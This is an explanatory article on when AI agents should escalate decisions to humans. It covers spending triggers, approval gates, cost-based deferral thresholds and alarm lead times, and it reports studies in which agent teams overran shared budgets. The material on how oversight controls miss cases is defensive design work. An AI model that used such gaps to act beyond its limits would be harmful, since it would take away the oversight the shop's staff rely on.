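# When an AI agent must stop for a human: thresholds, event triggers and oversight by exception

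## What does it mean to bring in a human before a boundary is crossed?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that change things outside it, such as tools that send emails, edit files or move money. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that turns text into more text, and ordinary software converts some of that text into actions. People don't watch most of the steps, and agents are useful largely because they don't have to. Oversight therefore depends on rules that people write beforehand about when the agent must stop and let a person decide.

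A *boundary* is an outcome that must not occur without a person's consent. A *trigger* is a rule that pauses the agent, or alerts a person, when its condition holds. *Escalation* means passing a decision from the agent to a person, called the *reviewer*.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, checks the complaint against the returns policy, and pays or declines. The average refund is $80, and each staff review costs the shop $4. The agent may pay up to $200 per refund without staff approval, and total payments may not exceed $10,000 a day.

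### Why a trigger is not a boundary

The $200 rule and the $10,000 rule do different jobs. The $10,000 rule sets the boundary, which is the total the shop is willing to refund in a day without a person's agreement. The $200 rule is a trigger that holds any single refund above $200 until a member of staff has looked at it, on the theory that the expensive mistakes will be among the large refunds.

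That trigger doesn't protect the boundary by itself, because it never fires on refunds of $200 or less, however many there are. The 126th refund of the day would take the total over $10,000 at the average of $80, and the 51st would if every refund were $200. The shop also needs a trigger based on the running total. It has to fire before the total passes $10,000, because a reviewer who learns about the 126th refund after the money has left can only try to recover it.

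A trigger can also fire when the boundary is not close. At nine in the morning, with $600 paid out so far, a customer asks for a $230 refund on a broken suitcase. The trigger fires, the reviewer finds everything in order, and the day's total was never near $10,000. The suitcase refund is a *false alarm*, a case that fired a trigger unnecessarily, while the 126th refund is a *miss*, a case that should have fired a trigger but didn't. Both errors are possible because the trigger and the boundary are different things.

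There is also a gap between what a boundary is about (money, in this case) and what a trigger can read (a number in a payment request). *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a real invoice automation that shows this gap. It runs on n8n, an open-source platform where people build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. Each box performs one operation, such as a database query or a call to a language model. Someone uploads an invoice to Slack, the workplace chat program. Text-recognition software reads it, a language model picks out the vendor and the amounts, and ordinary code then fixes the formatting, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing database records. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who can approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid, or archive it.

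That design is sensible, but the checks mainly look for malformed, duplicate, inconsistent or ambiguous output. Tang and colleagues point out that the checks do not fully compare the output with the original invoice. If the model reads $1,800 as $1,300 and the output has no other problems, the case may well go through without anyone being alerted.

The shop can therefore move a trigger and leave the boundary alone. It might lower the $200 trigger to $150 for a week, see how much extra work that makes for the staff, and put it back. The $10,000 boundary sets how much money may go out in a day without anyone agreeing, and it doesn't change when the agent gets better or the staff get busier.

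### The five parts of a trigger

"Get a human to check the big ones" is not yet a trigger. Somebody has to settle five things before software can carry it out:

1. The signal it reads. This could be the amount of a refund, the running total, the number of payments in an hour, the agent's stated confidence, or simply which tool the agent is calling.
2. The condition, such as "above $200".
3. What happens to the agent. The software might hold the one payment and let the agent get on with other customers, stop the agent altogether, or let the payment go through and send somebody a message.
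4. Who gets the call. It should be someone with the authority to say no and enough information to know when to.
5. What happens if nobody answers.

Designers can easily forget to plan for a reviewer who doesn't respond, and a bad rule for that case can defeat the purpose of a good trigger. Tang and colleagues describe an n8n template that handles this case explicitly. A language model improves a piece of submitted content, and the workflow sends an approval request by Slack or email. The workflow publishes the content if the reviewer approves it, follows a separate branch if the reviewer rejects it, and escalates to a manager if the request times out.

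Suppose a refund agent's request to pay $230 has waited an hour for human review. If the software then pays it automatically, the trigger only delays the payment by an hour when nobody reviews it. If the software declines it, honest customers lose out whenever the desk is short of staff. Passing the case to a manager avoids both problems, but a manager may also be unavailable, so the rule needs a final default. The most natural one is to hold the money until a person decides.

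### Thresholds and events, gates and alarms

A *threshold trigger* fires when a measured quantity (an amount, a rate or the agent's confidence) passes a set value. An *event trigger* fires when a named kind of action or situation occurs, however confident the agent is. A rule such as "ask when you are less than 90% sure" depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own reliability, whereas "ask before paying anyone who is not the original buyer" still works when the agent is confident but wrong.

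Triggers also differ in whether they pause the action. An *approval gate* pauses it until a person allows or refuses it, while an *alarm* notifies a person but lets the agent continue. Either can be used with a threshold or an event.

A refund can fall below a threshold and still set off an event trigger. Suppose a customer reports that a $180 coffee machine arrived cracked, attaches a photo, and asks for the money on a new card because the old one has expired. The agent finds the order, confirms that it falls within the returns period, and prepares the payment. The amount is below the shop's $200 threshold, but the shop also has an event trigger for any refund to a card that did not pay for the order. The payment therefore waits, however high the agent's confidence that the customer is honest. Someone on the refunds desk spends $4 worth of time reviewing the order, the photo and the reason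 for the stop, then allows or refuses the payment.

If the machine had cost $230 and the old card had still worked, the threshold would have stopped the refund instead, and the event rule would have let it through. A shop with only one of these rules would miss one of the two cases.

If the event trigger were an alarm instead of a gate, the same message would reach the same desk, but the $180 would already be on its way to the new card. If that card belonged to a thief, the shop would find out promptly but still lose the $180. Alarms make more sense where someone can undo the action, or where harm builds up slowly enough for a person to step in. For example, an alarm is a reasonable way to warn about the running total while plenty of the $10,000 is left.

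What the agent does when no trigger has fired depends on the kind of oversight. Under *oversight by consent*, the agent acts only after a person agrees. Under *oversight by exception*, it acts unless a trigger fires or a person steps in. People who write about autonomous weapons make roughly the same distinction with "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The refund agent needs consent above $200 and mostly runs by exception below that.

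Asking for consent before every refund, at $4 a review and an average refund of $80, would cost 5% of the money paid out, or $500 on a day when 125 average refunds use up the whole $10,000. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much an error costs. The $4 is wasted if the reviewer approves the refund without checking it.

### Where consent and exception come from

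Oversight by exception began as advice to managers. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911) described the head of a large business "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, initialling each one in the belief that this kept him in close touch with the firm. Taylor recommended the exception principle instead. An assistant first reviews condensed reports and points out departures from past averages or from the standard, both especially good and especially bad, so that the manager gets the full picture in a few minutes. In the vocabulary above, Taylor's assistant was an alarm rather than a gate, because the manager read about exceptions only after they had happened.

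Engineers faced a similar problem with machines that could do part of a job by themselves. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how that control varies with the degree of automation. In *supervisory control*, a person instructs a computer, the computer runs the machine for a while, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) applies this idea to airliners and uses Sheridan's list of the human's remaining tasks, which are planning, teaching the system, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is a known weakness, because people are poor at watching for rare faults. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the jobs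 that automation was creating as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

*Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots about two ways of managing automation. Under management by consent, the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it can start an action on its own. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not very critical.

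That roughly describes a refunds desk, which handles many cases with little money at stake in each. But a survey of preferences can't show which arrangement is safer, and 78.2% of the same pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, examined similar proposals for air traffic control, which would give aircraft more freedom over their own flight paths and make the controller a manager of exceptions.

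### How often do designs include a person?

Some evidence comes from 6,003 public n8n workflows that use a language model, collected by Tang and colleagues. n8n stores each workflow as a file that lists its boxes and the connections between them, so a program can follow the connections without running the workflow. Starting from each language-model box, their program searched up to six connections downstream for an action on an outside service, such as sending an email, and recorded what lay in between.

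| Between the model's output and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logic, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| No logic and no person | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| The search found no path to an outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| The search found no language-model box to start from | 372 | 6.20% |
| A person | 167 | 2.78% |

A person stood between the model's output and the action in 2.78% of the 6,003 workflows. That total includes workflows where the search found no outside action for anyone to approve. Among the 4,268 workflows with a path to an outside action, the share was 3.9%, only about one percentage point higher.

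The labelling rule could have made the figure too high or too low. A workflow went in the "person" row if any of its paths included a human approval, even if other paths went straight to an action. But the program counted an approval only if it found an approval-type box or an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval"; words like "review" or "confirm" were not enough. It could also miss human control that has no approval box. Tang and colleagues note that a workflow that saves an email as a draft keeps a person in control, because somebody still has to press send. They checked 200 workflows by hand and report that the program had traced the paths correctly. The general finding that approval steps were rare is probably more reliable than the exact percentage.

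The 41.80% in the top row shouldn't be read as a measure of oversight either, because a box that checks the format of the model's output counts as logic, just like a box that compares an amount with $200. Many of these workflows are also not agents in the full sense. The model was mainly used to plan and carry out multi-step tasks in 999 of them (16.64%), while the most common main use was writing text (31.12%).

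Tang and colleagues warn that these findings describe designs, not behaviour at run time. The files contain no live outputs and no record of which branches ran. Public templates may also lean towards tutorials and demonstrations, while many production workflows stay private, and a company that downloads a template can add its own approval step. The 2.78% is a share of published designs, and it could be far from the share of actions that people approve, because a workflow with an approval step might run once a month while one without might run ten thousand times a day.

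## How uncertain must an agent be before it hands over a decision?

A review is worth paying for when it costs less than the expected loss from acting without it. Suppose the refund agent wants to pay an average refund of $80, and p is the probability that paying is right. If the shop pays without a review, it loses $80 with probability 1 - p. A review costs $4. Assume for now that the reviewer always finds the right answer. The expected loss from paying without a review is $8 at p = 90%, which justifies the review, but only 80 cents at p = 99%, which does not.

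Write c_e for the cost of an error and c_r for the cost of a review. The agent should escalate when (1 - p) × c_e is greater than c_r, which is the same as

p < 1 - c_r/c_e.

For the shop, the threshold is 1 - 4/80, or 95%. It depends only on the two prices, so a better agent has the same threshold, but its confidence falls below it less often.

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, to rejections (characters that the machine declines to read) and to correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Declining became known as the *reject option*, and the threshold is usually called Chow's rule, after his second paper, from 1970. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, restate the rule for agents built on language models and prove that 1 - c_r/c_e is the only threshold that minimises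 expected cost. Their proof assumes *calibration*, meaning that stated confidence matches accuracy, so answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

### What a wrong confidence figure costs

Calibration matters most near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where true probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Likewise, the refund agent loses money if it confuses 92% with 97%, which lie on opposite sides of its threshold, but not if it confuses 97% with 99.9%.

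A second theorem by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju covers an agent whose confidence is always off by the same amount. If the refund agent overstates its confidence by five points, a 95% threshold works like a 90% one. A refund with a true probability of 92% goes out unreviewed at an expected loss of $6.40, when a review would have cost $4. If the agent understates its confidence by three points, it asks about refunds that are 97% safe, and the shop spends $4 to avoid an expected loss of $2.40. Expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. (Most of the language models they tested did misjudge their own accuracy.)

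Real errors in confidence are rarely so uniform. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the shop, an agent might be well calibrated on clothing but overconfident on electronics, so a single 95% cut-off would let through electronics refunds that are really 88% safe. A higher cut-off for electronics would fix that. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls Chow's rule inappropriate when confidence scores are inexact estimates from data.

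The practical alternative is to try many cut-offs on past cases with known answers and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the moderation firm Zefr, did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They priced a review as the reviewer's time times the hourly wage, and an error as the business lost when customers leave over undetected mistakes. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, compared with 0.05 for the shop. They then trained a small statistical model to predict whether the language model's verdict was correct, using the probabilities behind the verdict, the language model's stated confidence and any flag that the evidence or the policy was unclear.

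Their headline savings are overstated because the cost formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It charges for every error that slips through and also subtracts the cost of every error a reviewer catches. With GPT-4o mini on a set of English texts, they report that the cost fell from $132 under the best standard confidence measure to $38. Having no reviewers cost $127 on a test set with 150 errors, or about 85 cents per error. That puts a review at about 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone should have cost about $80. With the benefit counted once, the published figures imply a total of roughly $123. That is much less than the standard measure's total of about $219 on the same count, but only slightly less than the cost of having no reviewers.

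The double counting also makes escalation look more valuable than it is. The cost rule would set the threshold at 36%, but Bachar and colleagues found that costs were lowest with a threshold near 50%. On a second dataset, made up of short videos in 12 languages, the method helped some language models and made little difference for others.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Now let the reviewer be right with probability h, whatever the case. Escalating costs c_r plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own errors, (1 - h) × c_e. The agent should escalate only when (1 - p) × c_e is greater than that sum, which gives

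p < h - c_r/c_e.

The threshold drops from 95% to 92% if the shop's reviewers are right 97% of the time, and to 85% if they are right 90% of the time. With the less accurate reviewers, reviewing an $80 refund costs $4 in wages and an expected $8 in mistakes. An agent that is 88% sure does better by going ahead, because its own expected mistakes cost $9.60. Escalating to a poor reviewer is worth less because the shop pays the same wage but prevents fewer mistakes.

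*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the same logic for a cheap model that can pass cases to a more expensive one. Passing a case on is optimal if the expected reduction in error exceeds the cost of calling the second model. The choice therefore depends on how the agent's chance of error compares with that of whoever would take over, but the agent's confidence reflects only its own.

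Treating h as constant is a simplification. A blurred photo of a cracked cup is hard for the agent and probably hard for the reviewer too. If staff are right 97% of the time overall but only 80% of the time on blurred photos, the threshold for those photos is 75%, not 92%. An agent that is 85% sure about a blurred photo should therefore not hand the case over, and asking the customer for a better photo would help more.

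### Large and small refunds

The shop doesn't lose $80 on every bad refund. If L is the loss from a particular error, the agent should escalate when (1 - p) × L is greater than c_r. This makes the confidence the agent needs depend on the amount:

| Refund at stake | Reviewer always right | Reviewer right 97% of the time | Reviewer right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 80% | 77% | 70% |
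| $40 | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| $80 | 95% | 92% | 85% |
| $200 | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| $400 | 99% | 96% | 89% |

With a perfect reviewer, the shop's $200 limit is right for an agent that is correct 98% of the time, because 2% of $200 is $4. The limit should be $80 for an agent that is correct 95% of the time and $400 for one that is correct 99% of the time. A fixed limit is therefore right for only one level of accuracy. The shop's limit stops the $230 suitcase refund even if the agent is 99% sure and the expected loss is only $2.30, but it allows a $150 refund when the agent is 90% sure and the expected loss is $15.

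Higher stakes also never raise the threshold above h, the reviewer's accuracy, so it stays below 100% when the reviewer is fallible. This rule never sends a case to a reviewer who is less accurate than the agent, so a shop that is nervous about a $5,000 refund needs a better reviewer, or two of them.

L need not equal the refund amount either. Refusing an honest customer can cost more than the $80 refund, because they may not come back. Like the $200 trigger, the rule applies to each refund separately, so it can't enforce the $10,000 boundary.

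### A desk with a queue

The $4 price assumes that a reviewer is available. Suppose the desk can handle 20 reviews a day and the cost rule picks out 35 refunds. It makes sense to rank them by the expected loss that a review would remove and take the top 20. If reviewing the 20th removes $9 of expected loss, a review in effect costs $9, because reviewing a lower-ranked refund would mean skipping one where a review saves at least that much. An $80 refund then reaches the desk only if the agent is less than 89% sure.

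Chow also covered this situation, where the aim is instead to make as few errors as possible at a given rejection rate. Researchers now call this approach *selective prediction* or *selective classification*. The system answers only some cases, and the designer fixes how many it may decline or how many errors it may make. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's result about the curve relating errors to rejections. As the system rejects more cases, errors fall quickly at first and then more slowly, and the slope of the curve at any point equals the cost of a rejection there. In a shop that reviews refunds, the first few reviewers catch many errors, but reviewers hired later mostly read refunds that were fine.

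Ranking needs the whole day's cases at once, but customers write in one at a time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold for deciding each case as it arrives. The threshold is 1 - M(b)/c_e, where b is the number of cases already waiting and M(b) is the full cost of adding one more, including the review itself and the extra wait for every case behind it. As the queue grows, M(b) rises and the threshold falls, so the agent must handle more doubtful cases by itself, until the queue is full and it can no longer escalate any.

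Their experiments set a penalty of 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case, with a 35% chance that a reviewer would clear a case in any round. Without the waiting penalty, the threshold would be 75%. With it, the threshold never exceeds about 69%, even when no cases are waiting. Lowering the threshold as the queue grows is a reasonable way to allocate scarce attention, but it is uncomfortable as a safety rule, because a rush of bad cases lowers the threshold just when more of them need review.

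A second difficulty is that staff discover whether the agent was right only on the cases they review. If the agent gets its first few shoe refunds right and the shop stops checking shoe refunds, the shop won't find out if that early record was misleading. Saketos and colleagues deal with this by using the lowest accuracy that the reviews so far make plausible, starting at zero for a kind of case that nobody has checked. The system therefore refers cases to a person often at first and less often as evidence comes in. A shop could get similar protection by having staff check a few randomly chosen refunds that the agent paid on its own.

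They tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. A language model answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. This signal was nearly useless on the medical questions. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two models was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that trusted the confidence score without adjustment incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method. The same policy was competitive on the mathematics problems, where agreement tracked accuracy. The analysis assumes that experts are always right and that the mix of cases does not change.

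### Learning who should decide

A shop could estimate p and h separately and compare them. *Learning to defer* instead trains the hand-over rule directly, from past cases that record the right answer and what the human expert decided. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "hand over" as one more answer the model can give. The model scores each ordinary answer and the hand-over option, and a standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Training raises the share of the correct answer in every case, and also raises the share of "hand over" in cases the expert got right.

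With ideal training, the model gives each ordinary answer a share equal to its probability divided by 1 + h, and gives handing over a share of h divided by 1 + h. Picking the largest share therefore means handing over when the expert's h exceeds the model's best p, and h can now differ from case to case. Mozannar and Sontag also allow an extra charge for the expert's time, which brings back the review cost.

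Training the model and the hand-over rule together can beat training the model first. In one example, there are two groups of cases, the expert is perfect on the larger group, and the model can only draw one straight line between the possible answers. If the model is trained alone, it has to fit both groups and probably ends up bad at both. Training it together with the hand-over rule lets it learn the smaller group well and leave the larger one to the expert. Similarly, if the shop's staff already spot doctored photos, it is more useful for the agent to learn the warranty rules they keep getting wrong than to get slightly better at spotting those photos. A shop that rents a finished language model can't retrain it this way, but it can still train the hand-over rule.

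Minimising this training loss is mathematically guaranteed to lead to the best possible hand-over rule, provided the model is flexible enough to represent that rule and has enough data to find it. This guarantee, called *consistency*, also assumes that the expert behaves in use as in the training records. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop with 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the accuracy of the shop's reviewers fell by 11 points before lunch, the right threshold would also fall by 11 points, and a rule trained on their average performance would send them too many cases.

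Mou and colleagues add a memory of the expert's recent successes and failures, so that the system sends fewer cases to someone who has recently been making more mistakes. Their method beat standard learning to defer on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech, although all three tests used simulated experts whose accuracy drifted. The method also depends on someone checking the expert's decisions afterwards, which can be slow, since a refunds desk may not learn for weeks that it approved a fraud.

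### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

The cost rule needs a trustworthy p. Without one, a designer can use *conformal prediction*, which relies on a sample of past cases with known answers. The designer chooses a score that should be low when an answer fits the case and high when it doesn't. In the usual calculation, given in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), the designer sorts the scores of the correct answers from n past cases from lowest to highest. For a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 - α), with the position rounded up.

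Say the shop has 199 old refunds and tolerates 5% errors. The threshold is the 190th-lowest score. For a new refund, the software keeps each answer, "pay" or "decline", that scores no higher than this. If it keeps exactly one, the agent acts on it. If it keeps both or neither, the case goes to a person. If the new refund is just like the old ones, the software will keep the correct answer at least 95% of the time. This is because the correct answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 200th, and the first 190 positions fall within the threshold.

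The guarantee limits confident errors as a share of all refunds, including those the agent hands over, so the error rate among refunds it handles alone can be higher. If the agent acts alone on 40% of refunds, confident errors in 5% of *all* refunds mean errors in 12.5% of those it handles alone. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) controls the first rate for language models that may decline to answer, by adjusting a confidence threshold until confident errors are rare enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) is designed to limit the second rate, the share of errors among accepted answers, while accepting as many answers as that limit allows. A shop that wants to know how often its unsupervised refunds are wrong should ask for a guarantee on the second rate.

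All of this assumes *exchangeability*, which means that old and new cases would be statistically indistinguishable if shuffled together. A change in the mix of cases breaks this assumption. Suppose the agent makes confident errors on 2% of clothing refunds and 20% of electronics refunds. With nine clothing cases for every electronics case, the overall rate is 3.8%, within the 5% limit. In December, half the refunds are for electronics, and the rate rises to 11%. Neither the agent nor the threshold has changed, and the software will still report that it is running at 5%.

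Fraud is worse, because the people sending the cases have a reason to change them. If thieves find that a certain kind of photo gets paid without questions, they will send more of those photos, and a sample from last spring can't represent the new cases. The shop can recalibrate with fresh cases, but somebody has to label them first, and the guarantee doesn't hold until the recalibration is done. The cost rule and learning to defer have the same weakness, since both rely on accuracy estimates from old cases. The weakness is easier to forget with conformal prediction because the result comes with a proof.

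### Handing over part of a decision

A reviewer doesn't always need to see the whole case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a decision deserve human attention when a model has already assessed all of them. Under a simple linear model, the value of asking a person about one factor is how much of the human judgment the AI's assessment fails to predict, multiplied by how strongly that unexplained part bears on the outcome. The size of the disagreement between person and machine doesn't determine this value. For example, software can correct the refund agent's scores if it always rates damage 20% too high, but a person has to look at the photos if the agent gives them all the same score.

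The researchers tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. Three language models each scored papers on ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence, to help predict the average score, from 1 to 10, that reviewers gave. When asked directly for an overall score, GPT-5 mini was off by about 1.87 points on average, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 rejected papers. A statistical model fitted to its aspect scores cut the error to about 0.70. Human judgments on all ten aspects lowered the error to 0.481, and human judgments on three aspects, combined with the AI's scores, lowered it to 0.475. With the other two language models, using human judgments on three aspects gave an error within 0.013 of the error with human judgments on all ten.

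The formula chose the same three aspects for every paper: evidence, originality and significance. Once the formula had identified them, a fixed list of those three did just as well. Choosing aspects at random or by predicted disagreement between AI and human did noticeably worse.

However, no reviewer answered three questions instead of ten. A language model extracted the "human judgments" from the published reviews, and those same reviews supplied the scores to be predicted, which inflates the result. Tan and colleagues reran the test with one reviewer's judgments and the other reviewers' scores. Human judgments on three aspects then closed 88.7% to 94.5% of the gap between predicting from the AI's assessments alone and predicting from those plus all ten human judgments, compared with 93.5% to 97.8% in the first test. The approach still looks promising, but the study can't show that it saves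 reviewers time or leads to better decisions.

The formula also never selected ethics. It selects factors on which human judgments vary, and those on ethics hardly did because only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend always sending such factors to a person, regardless of the formula. Doing so for ethics added one question per paper and changed the prediction error by at most 0.0071.

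## How far ahead of a limit must a trigger fire?

An alarm has to fire early because the agent keeps paying while somebody reads the message. Suppose spending rises by at most r dollars a minute, the software takes d minutes to notice, and a person takes t minutes to respond. Up to r(d + t) more dollars can go out before anyone stops the agent, so the alarm must fire when the total reaches

limit - r(d + t).

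Suppose the refund agent can pay out at most $100 a minute, the running total updates every five minutes, and staff need 20 minutes to see the alarm, understand it and stop the agent. The agent can pay out up to another $2,500 in those 25 minutes, so the alarm must fire at $7,500 to protect the $10,000 boundary.

A gate doesn't need this margin. Before each payment, the software adds the amount to the running total and holds the payment if the sum would pass $10,000. If the total is $9,950, a $40 refund goes out but an $80 refund waits. The reviewer can take 20 minutes or two days over the $80, because the money stays in the account. An alarm at $7,500 is still useful because it gives a manager time to look through the day's refunds, and perhaps agree to a higher limit, before honest customers have to wait.

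### Is there enough time to act?

Engineers who design alarms for chemical plants do the same calculation in reverse. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) divide the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the rate at which the reading changes. The result is the *lead time*, the time between the trigger firing and the agent (or the plant) crossing the boundary if nobody acts. If the shop set its alarm at $9,000, the lead time at $100 a minute would be 10 minutes, which is too short when detection and response take 25.

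Within the lead time, a plant operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Akintoye and Harrow cite an industry guideline that allows at least 20 to 30 minutes for this when safety depends on the alarm. They simulated three faults in a unit that separates xylene from other hydrocarbons. In all three, the lead time fell well short of the guideline, even though in one of them the pressure alarm fired at 0.9 bar and the column could withstand 5.3 bar. They concluded that an alarm could not count as effective protection. A process that moves this fast needs an automatic shutdown, just as an agent that spends quickly needs a gate.

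Even 20 minutes doesn't guarantee a response. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, gives 90% as a representative chance of success for a trained operator who has more than 20 minutes, clear signs of trouble and no gaps in monitoring. Staff on a refunds desk, who also answer the phone, will probably do worse.

The calculation also assumes the reading is right. Akintoye and Harrow recount how a level sensor failed on a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Britain, so the high-level alarm didn't sound. A separate switch that should have shut off the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded. No margin helps if the running total has stopped updating, so the shop should treat a stale total as a reason to hold payments.

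### When the rate is uncertain

The average rate is the wrong value for r. If the shop pays out $10,000 over a ten-hour day, it averages about $17 a minute, which would put the alarm at about $9,580. If a fault then pushed spending to $100 a minute, staff would have about four minutes to respond.

The shop could find in its records the most it has ever paid out in 25 minutes, and add a margin for worse days. Akintoye and Harrow handle uneven rates similarly, by simulating each fault instead of assuming a constant rate. However, old records can't contain a new kind of fault, such as a loop that sends the same refund repeatedly.

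Enforcing the maximum rate in software is safer. If the software releases at most one payment every two minutes, and no payment exceeds $200, spending averages at most $100 a minute whatever the agent tries to do. The shop normally makes about one refund every five minutes, so this cap would rarely delay anyone. But a single $200 refund could set off the alarm by taking the total from $7,499 to $7,699, so a careful shop would also subtract one maximum payment and set the alarm at $7,300.

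The estimate of the response time, t, should be equally pessimistic. If the agent works through the night and nobody reads messages until eight, t is several hours, so the shop needs a gate.

### Several agents and one limit

Now suppose the shop runs five agents. If each has its own $10,000 limit, together they can pay out $50,000 without breaking a rule. They could instead check one shared total against a single $10,000 limit, but they can still exceed it if they all check at the same moment. If the total is $9,800, each agent finds room for a $200 refund. All five pay, and the total reaches $10,800, which is $800 over the limit.

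In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this race with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units for calls to a language model. Each agent checked the budget before its call and recorded its usage afterwards. All three found the budget untouched, then used 23 units each, for a total of 69. This happened in all 30 trials. Khan had set the model to give nearly the same output every time, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice. Khan also collected 110 public reports about agent budgets, of which 63 describe confirmed overruns and 11 involve this kind of failure.

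The remedy is to *reserve* the money before paying. In one indivisible step, the software checks that the new refund would not push the sum of payments made and amounts reserved past $10,000, and if it would not, adds the refund to the reserved amount. When the total is $9,800, the first agent to ask reserves the remaining $200, and the other four find nothing left. In Khan's experiment, reserving first reduced overruns from 30 in 30 to none.

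Afterwards the software has to settle each reservation. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the layer of software that agents run on, the system releases the reservation if the action certainly never started and charges the actual amount if it finished. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, the system charges the maximum. The shop should therefore count a $150 refund that timed out on its way to the bank as paid until somebody finds out whether it went through.

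Reserving has little downside when the amount is known, as with a refund. The price of a call to a language model is only known afterwards, so the software must reserve a cautious estimate. Khan's agents each reserved 31 units for a call that cost 23, so only one of the three could run within the budget of 60. In a test on a working agent framework with a five-cent cap, the software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest, leaving almost a cent unspent.

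A designer can also split the limit into quotas, such as $2,000 for each of the five agents. This removes the need for a shared total, but a busy agent can run out while another has money left. Quotas can also be too small to use. When Khan divided the 60 units equally, each agent got 20 but had to reserve 31, so none of them did any work.

It is tempting to skip all this and simply show the agents the running total. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested that on a task where three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) had 20 command runs between them. Each arrangement had five runs:

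| Arrangement | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Separate quotas of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 |

Seeing the count reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29, still well over the limit of 20. Only enforcement kept the teams within the limit, and the average task score did not fall under it. This was one task with one model, so the exact counts matter less than their cause, which is that no agent had the job of refusing.

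In an earlier round of Heng's tests, the guard made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger, while the teams were overspending on shell commands. A shop could make the same mistake by counting card refunds but not store credit.

### Totals, time windows and tiers

Neither a limit on each action, like the $200 trigger, nor a limit on the number of actions caps the total by itself. Khan compared five existing tools against a fixed spending cap. Three limited the number of steps or turns, and the other two reacted to spending only after a call had gone through. All five exceeded the cap in every run.

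A running total also needs a time window. If the shop's total resets at midnight, the agents can pay $10,000 just before and another $10,000 just after. A rolling window prevents this by always adding up the last 24 hours. Shorter windows catch sudden changes sooner. At $100 a minute, an alarm for $1,000 in any half-hour fires after ten minutes, while the alarm on the daily total takes 75 minutes to reach $7,500. Spending of $30 a minute would never set off the half-hour alarm but would eventually set off the daily one, so it makes sense to have both.

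The shop could respond in stages. It could message the manager when the total reaches $7,500, require approval for refunds above $50 from $9,000, and hold every refund that would take the total past $10,000. The same formula gives the spacing between these stages. At $100 a minute, the total goes from $7,500 to $9,000 in 15 minutes, before the manager has had the full 25 minutes. If the manager is meant to resolve the problem before customers start waiting for approval, the message has to go out at $6,500.

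Triggers on a rate or a rolling total also need separate values for stopping and restarting. Suppose the agents stop when refunds in the past hour reach $2,000 and restart as soon as the total drops below that. When an old refund leaves the window, the agents restart, the next refund stops them again, and staff get a message each time. Restarting only below $1,200 prevents this. Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) also uses two values to define an alarm flood, which begins above, for example, ten alarms in ten minutes and ends only when the rate drops below five.

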